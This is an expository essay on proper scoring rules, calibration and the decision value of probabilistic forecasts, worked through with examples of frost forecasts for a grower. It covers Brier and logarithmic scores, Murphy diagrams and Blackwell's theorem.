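# Rewarding forecasts for their usefulness in decisions instead of their calibration

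## Forecasts, scores, calibration and decisions

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of each possible outcome of an uncertain event. Forecasters now routinely issue them for weather, floods, renewable energy, financial risk, epidemics and preventive medicine. For an event that either happens or does not, the forecast is one number between 0 and 1, and this case is enough to explain most of what follows.

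Anyone who pays for forecasts, or trains a model to produce them, has to decide what to reward. They can reward accuracy, by comparing the stated probabilities with what happened over many cases, or usefulness, by adding up the gains and losses from decisions people made because of the forecasts. The two often agree, since better probabilities should lead to better decisions. But a forecaster who learns only from the results of decisions learns only what those decisions depend on, and sometimes learns to state something other than the truth. Explaining when that happens requires some theory about rewards for accuracy, much of it from weather forecasting, and a small decision problem to try it on.

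### Scoring rules and honest reports

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the observed outcome into a reward. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that forecasters could not manipulate by being dishonest. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a penalty, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not.

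Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p and is thinking of reporting r. The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)².

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the event remains given what the forecaster knows, and it does not depend on the report. The term (p − r)² is the amount that the report r adds to the expected penalty. It is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the best report is the belief itself. A forecaster whose belief is 0.3 has an expected penalty of 0.21 if they report 0.3 and 0.25 if they report 0.5. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between the belief and the report.

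A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than one's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The calculation above shows that the Brier score, for which lower is better, is strictly proper.

Some natural-looking scores reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. The linear score, for example, gives the forecaster a reward equal to the probability they assigned to the outcome that happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe it as intuitively appealing but improper. With a belief of 0.3, the honest report earns 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 on average, while a report of 0 earns 0.7. A forecaster who understands the rule will push every probability to 0 or 1. Other rules are proper but not strictly proper, which means that an honest report earns the highest expected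 reward, but other reports can earn just as much. If the forecaster earns 1 when the outcome with the higher stated probability happens, and 0 otherwise, then with a belief of 0.3 every report below 0.5 has the same expected reward.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, and it penalizes confident errors heavily. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Among public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

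### What a wrong report costs

John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp, stated propriety in its modern form in 1956 and found the general recipe behind such rules, which Gneiting and Raftery later extended. The recipe starts from a convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never bends downwards. Write G′(r) for its slope at r. A forecaster who reports r then receives

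G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens, and
G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not.

Apart from technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has this form, and it is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex. To see why it works, average the two rewards using the belief p. The result is G(r) + G′(r)(p − r), which is the height at p of the straight line that touches the curve at r. An honest forecaster gets G(p), a point on the curve itself. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so honesty never loses. The expected cost of reporting r instead of p is the gap

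G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r).

Mathematicians call this gap the Bregman divergence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes it geometrically, as the vertical distance at one point between the curve and its tangent at another point.

The Brier score comes from G(r) = −r(1 − r), and its gap is again (p − r)². The logarithmic score comes from G(r) = r log r + (1 − r) log(1 − r), and its gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another.

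The expected score lost by reporting r when one believes p depends on the curvature of G, its second derivative G″. The loss equals the integral of (p − t)G″(t) as t runs from r to p, so for small errors it is close to ½G″(p)(p − r)². The Brier curve has curvature 2 everywhere, so an error of 0.2 always loses 0.04. The logarithmic curve has curvature 1/(r(1 − r)), which is 4 at r = 0.5 and about 101 at r = 0.01. Under that score (with natural logarithms), the same error of 0.2 loses 0.08 when one believes 0.3 and reports 0.5, but 0.46 when one believes 0.21 and reports 0.01. If the belief and the report lie on the same straight stretch of G, the misreport loses nothing. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) points out that a decision problem can generate a proper scoring rule. The curve for such a rule can have long straight stretches.

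Under every strictly proper scoring rule, the true probability is the best report. The rules differ on which of two wrong reports is worse, so choosing a score for imperfect forecasters means choosing which errors to penalize most. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that more data does not remove this difference. In a made-up example, half the days in a town have a 0.3 chance of rain and half have a 0.21 chance. Ann gets the drier days exactly right but says 0.55 on the wetter ones. Ben gets the wetter days right but says 0.01 on the drier ones. Ann's errors add 0.031 to the average Brier score and Ben's add 0.020, so Ben wins. On the logarithmic score, Ann's errors add 0.064 and Ben's add 0.23, so Ann wins.

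A score that does not fit the question at all can give absurd results. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value by three forecasters who each named a single number. The statistician knew the process that generated the data and forecast the true mean for each day. The optimist always said 5 and the pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician easily won on squared error, but the pessimist scored slightly better on absolute error (0.96 against the statistician's 0.97), and the optimist won on relative error, which is the miss divided by the forecast (0.87 against 0.97). The statistician lost on absolute error despite knowing the process because that score is lowest for a forecast of the median, which is less than half the mean in this skewed process. A forecaster who had the same knowledge, knew the score in advance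 and chose the best number for it matched or beat all three on every score.

### Calibration, informativeness and honesty

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases given that probability. For example, it happens in four out of ten cases given a probability of 0.4.

A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. If a valley has frost on 10 nights in every 100, someone who says 0.1 every night is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell one night from another. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, makes the same point with a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency. Gneiting and Raftery observe that forecasts from long-run climate averages are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, which is the concentration of a forecast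 on few outcomes. They want forecasts to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

Compare a better-informed forecaster in the same valley, who says 0.4 on 20 of the nights, with frost on 8 of them, and 0.025 on the other 80, with frost on 2. This forecaster is calibrated as well, but has sorted the nights into risky and safe ones. The average Brier score is 0.0675, against 0.09 for the base-rate forecaster. Allan Murphy, an American meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts that make the comparison exact:

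Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the base-rate forecaster's score, which here is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the forecaster's groups spread around the base rate, and is 0.0225 for the informed forecaster. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and is zero for both forecasters.

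Calibration is easy to confuse with honesty. A report is honest if it equals the forecaster's belief, even if that belief is badly wrong, whereas calibration depends on how reports compare with observed frequencies. An overconfident doctor who sincerely says 0.9 but is right seven times in ten is honest and miscalibrated. If the informed forecaster in the valley said 0.1 every night, the reports would be perfectly calibrated, but every one would be dishonest. Checking calibration alone would not reveal this, but under a strictly proper score the forecaster would expect to lose 0.0225 a night by withholding what they know.

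### A decision to protect or take the risk

A grower in the valley must decide whether to protect the crop for the night, which costs 20. If the grower does nothing and frost comes, the loss is 100.

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 20 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |

Protecting costs 20 for certain, and doing nothing costs 100p on average, where p is the probability of frost. The two are equal at p = 0.2, so the grower should protect if p is higher and take the risk if it is lower. The *best response* to a forecast is the action that would be optimal if the forecast were true. The *decision threshold* is the probability at which the best response switches, here 0.2.

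Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to the early twentieth century. If protection costs C and the loss is L, the same argument gives a threshold of C/L. Richardson lists ratios from the few studies that have measured them: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Real orchard owners would therefore protect at much lower probabilities than the grower in this example, whose costs were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

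The model assumes that only average cost matters. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, drops that assumption and examines how to keep a month's total losses from becoming ruinous. In the paper's worked example, the warning system with the lowest average loss raises a false alarm on 8 percent of the days without an event. Guarding against a very bad month requires a system that warns more readily, with false alarms on 23 percent of those days. Average cost is still the right place to begin, and the running example uses it.

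Here is how four forecasters perform in the valley if the grower treats their probabilities as correct. All except the base-rate forecaster identify the same 20 risky nights and 80 safe ones.

| Forecaster | Says on risky nights | Says on safe nights | Brier score | Grower's cost per 100 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 1,000 |
| Informed | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 600 |
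| Timid | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.080 | 1,000 |
| Alarmist | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.112 | 600 |

The timid forecaster has a better Brier score than the base-rate forecaster but saves the grower nothing, because 0.15 is still below the 0.2 threshold. The alarmist has the worst Brier score of the four but is worth as much to the grower as the informed forecaster, because the exaggerated probabilities all stay on the correct side of the threshold. A user with a long enough record could correct the timid and alarmist forecasts by replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency, which Richardson notes generally removes such biases. This would not help the base-rate forecaster, who always gives the same probability.

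### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, introduced the standard terms for this kind of discrepancy. He distinguished *consistency*, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement; *quality*, the match between forecasts and observations; and *value*, the benefit that decision makers get from using the forecasts. Consistency is honesty in the sense used above. The Brier column of the table measures quality, and the drop in the grower's costs measures value. Murphy also warned that value depends nonlinearly on quality and, as the alarmist's forecasts illustrate, need not rise with quality when quality is treated as a single number.

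The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives more realistic examples in its guide to verification methods. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores poorly on most standard measures, but may still be very useful to the person writing the public forecast.

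The guide also suggests that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss is expensive, as with fog at airports. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no warning, because issuing one already involves deciding how much risk is enough to act on. It is much harder to defend for a probability. If the honest, calibrated probability of fog is 0.15, an airport with a lot to lose can get the same protection by acting at a threshold of 0.1. Another user, who can spend 20 to prevent a loss of 100, should act only above 0.2. If the forecaster says 0.3 for the airport's benefit, that user will spend 20 to avoid an expected loss of 15. An honest probability lets each user apply their own costs instead of the airport's.

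Still, most people want forecasts for their value in making decisions, which is a reason to reward that value directly. What forecasters learn to report under such a reward, and when it improves decisions, depends on who they are and what they stand to gain. An engineer can fit a predictive model to the costs of the decisions it leads to instead of to the outcomes. A client can pay an expert according to how the recommended action turned out. Some forecasters gain or lose from the decision itself, regardless of their accuracy, like an adviser who would earn a commission on the frost protection.

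## The scoring rule hidden in a decision

The most direct way to reward a forecaster for usefulness is to pay them whatever the user's decision earns. Suppose the grower always takes the best response to the forecast. Write y for the outcome, u(a, y) for the payoff of action a when the outcome is y, and a*(r) for the best response to a report of r. The forecaster then receives

S(r, y) = u(a*(r), y).

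This formula turns a stated probability and an outcome into a reward, so it is a scoring rule. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects the average payoff of a*(r) under p. By definition, a*(p) has the highest average payoff under p of all actions, so no report earns a higher expected reward than r = p, which makes the rule proper.

The argument works for any number of actions and outcomes, and *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) uses it to describe much of statistical decision theory in terms of scoring rules. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) presents the same construction as a "revelation principle". An agent reports a belief instead of making the decision, and the scoring rule simulates the best decision for that belief and gives the agent the resulting payoff. Conversely, *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) points out that every proper scoring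 rule is the best-response payoff of some decision problem. The easiest example is the problem where the action is to name a probability and the payoff is the score.

### What one decision can reward

Suppose the true probability of frost tonight is 0.25, and compare three reports.

| Report | Grower's action | Expected cost | Expected Brier penalty added by the misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Protect | 20 | 0 |
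| 0.99 | Protect | 20 | 0.5476 |
| 0.19 | Do nothing | 25 | 0.0036 |

The honest report and the exaggerated one earn the forecaster the same payoff, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The Brier score and the grower's payoff also rank the errors differently. Under the Brier score, saying 0.99 adds a penalty about 150 times as large as saying 0.19 does. Under the grower's payoff, saying 0.99 adds no penalty, while saying 0.19 reduces the payoff by 5.

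The convex curve from the previous section explains this. For the grower's payoff, G(p) is a straight line, −100p, up to a kink at p = 0.2, and stays at −20 from there on. A misreport loses nothing unless it crosses the kink. If it does, it loses 100 times the distance from the belief to 0.2, however far beyond the threshold the report goes. A forecaster who believes 0.25 loses 5 whether they say 0.19 or 0.

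Someone who learns only from this reward therefore has good reason to find out which nights are riskier than 0.2, but no reason to distinguish a risk of 0.25 from one of 0.99. The truth is always among the best reports, so the reward doesn't encourage lying, but more detail doesn't increase the reward unless it changes the grower's action.

### Every proper score is an average over users

Another user with different costs might need that detail. To compare users, we can measure *decision loss*, which is the cost of the action a forecast leads to minus the cost of the best action in hindsight. The grower's decision loss is 20 for protecting the crop on a frost-free night, 80 for leaving it unprotected on a frosty night (the 100 lost minus the 20 that protection would have cost), and zero otherwise. The cost of the best action in hindsight depends only on the weather, so subtracting it doesn't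 change how forecasters rank.

Dividing by 100 gives a formula for a user with any threshold θ. The *threshold score* of a report r is a penalty of

θ if r is above θ and the event does not happen (a false alarm),
1 − θ if r is at or below θ and the event happens (a miss),
0 otherwise.

These scores are the building blocks of all the others. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved a version of this in 1966, and Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, extended it to a method of comparison that covers both the proper scoring rules and all simple two-action decisions. In the notation of Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is, apart from technical conditions, a sum of threshold scores Sθ over all θ between 0 and 1, with some non-negative weight w(θ) on each:

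S(r, y) = ∫ Sθ(r, y) w(θ) dθ.

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2. If there is no frost, every user with a threshold θ below the reported probability r has responded to a false alarm and loses θ. Twice the integral of θ from 0 to r is r², the Brier penalty. If there is frost, every user with a threshold above r has taken no precautions and loses 1 − θ. Twice the integral of 1 − θ from r to 1 is (1 − r)², again the Brier penalty.

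A report of 0.99 leads users with thresholds between 0.25 and 0.99 to protect when they should take the risk. A user with threshold θ in this range loses θ − 0.25 on average, and adding up these losses with weight 2 gives (0.74)², which is the penalty of about 0.55 for saying 0.99. The grower's threshold of 0.2 is below this range, so the grower does not incur this loss.

As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) sets out, the weight w(θ) is the curvature G″(θ) from the previous section. The curvature therefore measures how many users the score places at each threshold. For the logarithmic score the weight is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which grows without limit towards 0 and 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an even spread over the log-odds of the threshold, so the narrow range from 0.01 to 0.09 counts for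 about as much as the range from 0.5 to 0.91. The logarithmic score therefore penalises confident errors heavily, because they mislead users who protect against very small risks or who act only when they are almost certain.

*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that a proper score is strictly proper exactly when it puts some weight on every interval of thresholds. Rewarding accuracy with a strictly proper score therefore rewards usefulness, averaged over an imaginary population of users with every possible threshold. The grower's payoff corresponds to a population containing only the grower.

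With three or more outcomes, a payoff still produces a proper score by the same argument, but Ehm and colleagues explain that no family of building blocks is as simple as the one for two outcomes.

### Comparing forecasters one threshold at a time

An average can hide large differences between users, so the thresholds are worth looking at separately. Ehm and colleagues plot each forecaster's average threshold score against θ and call the plot a *Murphy diagram*, after Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in 1977. Lower curves are better, and the area under a curve is half the forecaster's Brier score.

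The table gives a few points from the Murphy diagram of the four forecasters in the valley. The numbers are total decision losses over 100 nights for users who, like the grower, would lose 100 to an unprotected frost but who pay different prices for protection.

| User's threshold | Informed | Timid | Alarmist | Base-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 250 | 250 | 450 | 450 |
| 0.12 | 320 | 320 | 1,080 | 880 |
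| 0.20 | 400 | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| 0.30 | 500 | 700 | 500 | 700 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 400 |

For example, a user with a threshold of 0.05 pays 5 for protection. If they follow the timid forecaster, they protect on the 20 risky nights, 12 of them needlessly, and fail to protect on two nights with frost. The false alarms cost 60 and the misses cost 190.

The timid forecaster, who was no use to the grower, does help the people in the first two rows. Most real orchard owners belong to this group because their thresholds are much lower.

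The informed forecaster does at least as well as the others in every row and at every threshold between the rows. When one forecaster's curve is nowhere above another's, the first forecaster *dominates* the second and does at least as well under every proper score. With a finite record, it is enough to compare the curves at the probabilities the forecasters stated, checking both sides of each jump. The timid forecaster's curve crosses the alarmist's, so neither dominates. The alarmist is better for the grower and anyone else with a threshold between 0.15 and 0.4, while the timid forecaster is better for most other users.

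Ehm and colleagues compared two sets of probabilities that the US economy was shrinking in each of 186 quarters. One came from a survey of professional forecasters and the other from a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The professionals had the better (lower) score at every threshold, though the difference was statistically significant only at low ones. They also had news from the current quarter that the model lacked.

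The same method was applied to ten forecasters of world events, using artificial data made to resemble a real tournament, and one forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. One forecaster was best over a wide range of thresholds, but each of four others was the sole best at some threshold. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) gives a reason to expect dominance to be rare. It relates dominance between calibrated predictors to their Lorenz curves, which economists use to compare income inequality, and observes that Lorenz curves that never cross are very rare in practice.

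### Scores for a known user

Anyone who knows roughly who will use a forecast can choose the weights to suit them. Buja and colleagues proposed the *beta family*, with weights

w(θ) = θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1).

Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score, and α = β = 0 gives the logarithmic score. If both parameters are positive, the weight centres on c = α/(α + β) and concentrates more tightly there as their sum grows. In the limit, the score becomes the threshold score at c. Researchers have used scores from this family to train language models to forecast.

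For the grower, c should be 0.2. With α = 2 and β = 8, a forecaster who believes 0.25 loses about six times as much by reporting 0.99 as by reporting 0.19, compared with 150 times under the Brier score. With α = 20 and β = 80, the forecaster loses more by reporting 0.19 than by reporting 0.99. Both choices of α and β give strictly proper scores, but the second score is so close to the grower's own payoff that it barely penalizes exaggeration.

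Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, call such scores "practically non-strict". In their example, with α = 30 and β = 90, a forecaster who always says 0.85 and one who always says 0.5 receive almost identical scores. Concentrating the weight on a known user therefore weakens the incentive to be precise elsewhere. Buja and colleagues argue for stopping short of the limit because, in practice, people seldom know their costs exactly. A score that covers a range of thresholds around the best guess protects them if the guess is a little off.

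A blunter option is to keep equal weights but drop the thresholds that no real user has. Medical statisticians had objected to the Brier score because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues respond with a version limited to a plausible range, such as 5 to 20 percent for deciding on a biopsy. The choice of range can change which forecaster does better. In the valley, over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2, users' average cost per 100 nights is 475 if they follow the timid forecaster and 725 if they follow the alarmist. Over thresholds from 0.15 to 0.3, the averages are 775 and 425. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends a more gradual version, in which the evaluator states a plausible distribution of users and reports the average score over it.

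Many evaluations adopt a threshold without discussing it. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. The most common measure at two of the conferences was accuracy, the share of yes-or-no classifications that are correct. Accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5 is a threshold score for a user who minds false alarms and misses equally. The informed forecaster in the valley never gives a probability above 0.4, so every forecast counts as "no frost". Since there are 10 frosts in 100 nights, this forecaster is right on 90 of them, the same number as the base-rate forecaster.

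Tailored weights can also help when fitting a model, particularly a *misspecified* one, meaning that the model family does not contain the true relationship. Buja and colleagues recreate an artificial example by Hand and Vinciotti in which the probability of an event rises around one corner of a square like a spiral ramp. At any threshold, a straight line separates the high-risk points from the low-risk ones, but the lines for 0.3 and 0.5 point in different directions. In a linear model, the lines for different thresholds are always parallel. Ordinary logistic regression, which uses the logarithmic score, therefore produces a compromise and gets the 0.3 line wrong. Fitting the same kind of model with weights concentrated near 0.3 recovers that line almost exactly.

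The gains on real data were smaller. Buja and colleagues predicted diabetes from medical records with logistic regression and with a linear model tailored by putting its weight on high probabilities, using 200 random splits of the data for each. The tailored model had clearly lower losses at a threshold of 0.95. At 0.9 the improvement was borderline, and at 0.5 the tailored model did slightly worse.

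### When proper scores disagree

Ann and Ben, the rain forecasters in the previous section, ranked differently under different scores. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) gives three conditions that together guarantee the same ranking under every strictly proper score: one forecaster knows everything the other knows and more, both models are correctly specified, and neither model has estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score.

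The first condition can fail even when both forecasters are honest and perfectly calibrated. Suppose frost occurs on 10 nights in 100. Cora can identify 4 nights on which frost is certain. She forecasts a probability of 1 on those nights and 0.0625 on the other 96, of which 6 have frost. Dan can identify 75 nights on which frost is impossible. He forecasts 0 on those nights and 0.4 on the other 25, which include all 10 nights with frost.

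| | Cora | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.056 | 0.060 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.224 | 0.168 |
| Decision loss per 100 nights, threshold 0.2 | 480 | 300 |
| Decision loss per 100 nights, threshold 0.5 | 300 | 500 |

Dan has the better logarithmic score, and Cora has the better Brier score. The grower should hire Dan, but a grower who chose by Brier score would hire Cora. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and Cora is better for users with thresholds above about 0.29, which make up most of the range.

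Patton gives a similar example for forecasts of a numerical quantity. One forecaster sees a signal of ordinary ups and downs, and the other sees only a "crisis" signal, which arrives 5 percent of the time but has a large effect. Which forecaster scores better depends on whether the loss function puts more weight on errors at low values, where the crises occur. Under every loss function in the comparison, the best forecast is the true mean.

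In data on US inflation from 1982 to 2016, Patton finds that professional forecasters were slightly more accurate than a survey of consumers under squared error, but that the consumers did better under some other loss functions of the same class. The two sets of forecasts were close. Ehm and colleagues, using nearly the same data, find that the uncertainty bands around the difference in performance include zero at every threshold.

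Rankings of people who forecast world events can shift much more. Merkle and Steyvers scored ten people on 21 questions from an online tournament. The correlation between their ranks under the Brier and logarithmic scores was only 0.15. The forecaster ranked third by the Brier score came last by the logarithmic score because of a few confident mistakes. When the weight was concentrated on high thresholds (α = 9, β = 3), the forecaster ranked sixth by the Brier score came first.

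Even the well-known advantage of averaging many people's forecasts depended on how the scoring rule weighted different thresholds. The average beat 519 of 624 individuals under the Brier score, but only 333 under a score that emphasized low thresholds, because it did well when nothing changed but badly when something did. Merkle and Steyvers suggest choosing c first, since the remaining choices made little difference to their results when c was between about 0.2 and 0.8.

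Patton concludes that whoever asks for forecasts should announce the exact loss function in advance, so that forecasters with imperfect models can decide which errors to avoid. Ehm and colleagues agree when a single client can state their costs, but a national weather service has many users, some of whom keep their costs confidential. For such cases, Ehm and colleagues recommend the Murphy diagram, which lets readers choose the threshold.

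### When the user does not best-respond

The proof that S is proper relied on the user taking the best action for the reported probability. If the grower distrusts forecasts and protects only when the stated probability is above 0.4, although the costs have not changed, a forecaster who believes 0.25 and shares those costs expects to lose 25 by saying so and 20 by saying 0.5. The reward is then improper, because the forecaster does better by exaggerating any risk between 0.2 and 0.4. If a nervous grower protects whenever the stated probability is above 0.1, the forecaster does better by understating risks between 0.1 and 0.2.

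In both cases the misreport corrects the grower's mistake and leads to a better decision. But it also gives a false probability to anyone else who reads the forecast, and it will mislead the grower if they start using the right threshold. A payer can avoid this by simulating the decision, as in the revelation principle, and paying the forecaster what the best response to the forecast would have earned instead of what the grower's actual choice earned. The forecaster then has no reason to compensate for the grower's habits, though a side payment that depends on the decision could still be a reason to misreport.

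A user may also depart from the face-value best response because the forecasts are miscalibrated. Flores and colleagues state that their scores assume users treat the number as a probability and choose the threshold that fits their costs. A user who instead looks for the threshold that works best in past data is in effect recalibrating the miscalibrated forecasts. A grower who corrected the timid forecasts this way would lose only 400 per 100 nights, but the threshold score at 0.2 would still record a loss of 800.

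The link between reports and payoffs also breaks down when decisions compete for a limited resource, such as intensive-care beds. A grower with enough fuel to protect the crop on only ten nights a season has to save it for the riskiest ones. The right action tonight then depends on the forecasts for other nights, so the payoff can't be calculated from tonight's report and weather alone. If all the season's forecasts are available in advance, only how they rank the nights by risk matters. The alarmist ranks the nights the same way as the informed forecaster, so their forecasts are worth exactly the same to this grower, however much fuel there is.

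## The value of information and when it parts from calibration

The comparisons so far ranked forecasters against each other, but not against having no forecast. The *value of information* is how much a decision maker's expected payoff rises when the forecast is available, so it depends on what the decision maker would have done without it.

Suppose the grower moves to a colder valley, with frost on 30 nights in 100 and the same costs. Without a forecast, doing nothing costs 30 a night on average and protecting costs 20, so the grower protects every night. With a perfect forecast, the grower would protect only on frosty nights, at an average cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6 a night. Perfect information is therefore worth 20 − 6 = 14 a night, which is the most any forecast can be worth.

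A calibrated forecaster might say 0.1 on half the nights and 0.5 on the other half. The grower then does nothing on the 0.1 nights, at an average cost of 10, and pays 20 for protection on the others. The average cost is 15, so this forecast is worth 5 a night. The table compares it with some alternatives. Where a row lists two probabilities, the forecaster gives each on half the nights.

| Forecast | Calibrated | Brier score | Grower's cost per night | Value |
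|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | Yes | 0.210 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.25 or 0.35 | Yes | 0.2075 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.5 | Yes | 0.170 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.15 or 0.9 | No | 0.251 | 15 | 5 |
| Perfect | Yes | 0 | 6 | 14 |

The forecast of 0.25 or 0.35 is calibrated and has a better Brier score than the base rate, but it is worth nothing to the grower, who protects in either case. The forecast of 0.15 or 0.9 relabels the 0.1 nights as 0.15 and the 0.5 nights as 0.9. It is miscalibrated and has a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 0.3, but it keeps the full value of 5 because the new labels, like the alarmist's exaggerations, stay on the correct side of the threshold.

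For a calibrated forecast p, the value of information is the average of G(p) minus G at the base rate, where G is the convex curve of expected payoffs from the earlier sections. This value is never negative, because the average of a convex function over a set of points is at least its value at their mean. When the payoff is the Brier score, the value of information equals the resolution term in Murphy's decomposition of that score.

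Miscalibrated forecasts have no such guarantee. If the forecaster said 0.05 and 0.15 instead of 0.1 and 0.5, a trusting grower would never protect and would pay 30 a night, 10 more than with no forecast.

### Blackwell's theorem

The forecast of 0.25 or 0.35 does help some people. A neighbour who pays 30 for protection is undecided without a forecast, and would save 2.5 a night by protecting only on the 0.35 nights. But the forecast of 0.1 or 0.5 would save the same neighbour 10 a night, and nobody could prefer the forecast of 0.25 or 0.35 to it, whatever decision they faced.

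An assistant could turn the better forecast into the weaker one by randomly passing on the wrong one of its two messages three times in eight. The chance of frost would then be 5/8 × 0.1 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.25 when the assistant passes on the lower message, and 0.35 when the assistant passes on the higher one. Anyone with the better forecast could do this garbling themselves, so they can always do at least as well as someone with only the weaker one.

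David Blackwell, an American statistician, proved in the early 1950s that source A is at least as valuable as source B to every decision maker if and only if B is a degraded version of A. B is degraded in this sense if a random process could produce its messages from A's without using the outcome. If no such process exists, some decision maker would do better with B.

Many pairs of sources fail this test in both directions. In the previous section, Cora knew of a few nights when frost was certain, and Dan knew of many when it was impossible. Garbling Cora's forecasts can't produce Dan's certainty that a night is safe, and garbling Dan's can't produce Cora's certainty of frost. By the theorem, each forecaster must therefore be more useful than the other to some decision-maker.

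For a yes-or-no event and calibrated forecasts, *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives a simple test of whether source A is at least as informative as source B. For each threshold t, compute each source's average of t − p over all its forecasts p, counting t − p as zero when p is above t. A is at least as informative as B if its average is at least as high at every t. Multiplied by 100, that average is what a user with threshold t saves per night compared with always protecting. For the grower and the forecast of 0.1 or 0.5, the saving is 100 × ½ × (0.2 − 0.1) = 5. For calibrated forecasters, Blackwell's order is therefore the same as dominance at every threshold in a Murphy diagram.

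### Comparing miscalibrated forecasters

Blackwell's theorem applies to users who know what each message means. A user who knows that events forecast at "0.9" happen half the time loses nothing from the wrong label. But most users have only the label, and sellers of predictive models usually have to choose between models that are all somewhat miscalibrated.

Feng and colleagues extend the comparison to this case by assuming that users choose the action that would be best if the stated number were correct. They define the *informativeness gap* of A over B as the most that any user could gain by switching from B to A. To keep the gap finite, they include only decisions in which each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes. The gap of A over B and the gap of B over A can both be positive, because A may be better for one user and B for another.

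The definition covers every possible decision, but a single threshold always attains the maximum because every proper score is a weighted sum of threshold scores. The score at threshold t is the average, over all cases, of t − y when the forecast was at or below t and zero otherwise, where y is the outcome. This is again the saving compared with always protecting, now calculated from what happened instead of what the forecaster predicted. The gap is twice the largest amount by which A's score exceeds B's at the same threshold. An evaluator can estimate it from past forecasts and outcomes alone, but needs about four times as many to halve the error.

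In an example from the paper, it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50 percent, which is perfectly calibrated. The other says 100 percent on 99 percent of rainy days, 0 percent on 99 percent of dry days, and either 49 or 51 percent on the rest. It rains on 51 percent of the days given a 49 percent forecast and on 49 percent of the days given a 51 percent forecast, so the second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated. It is still at least as good as the calibrated one for every user, and much better for most.

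Feng and colleagues add a forecaster who says 99 percent whenever it will rain and 1 percent whenever it will not. They state that some users would do better with a constant forecast of 50 percent, but this is wrong by their own formula. With the added forecaster, a user whose threshold is between 1 and 99 percent makes the right choice every day, and a user whose threshold is outside that range makes the same choices as with the constant forecast.

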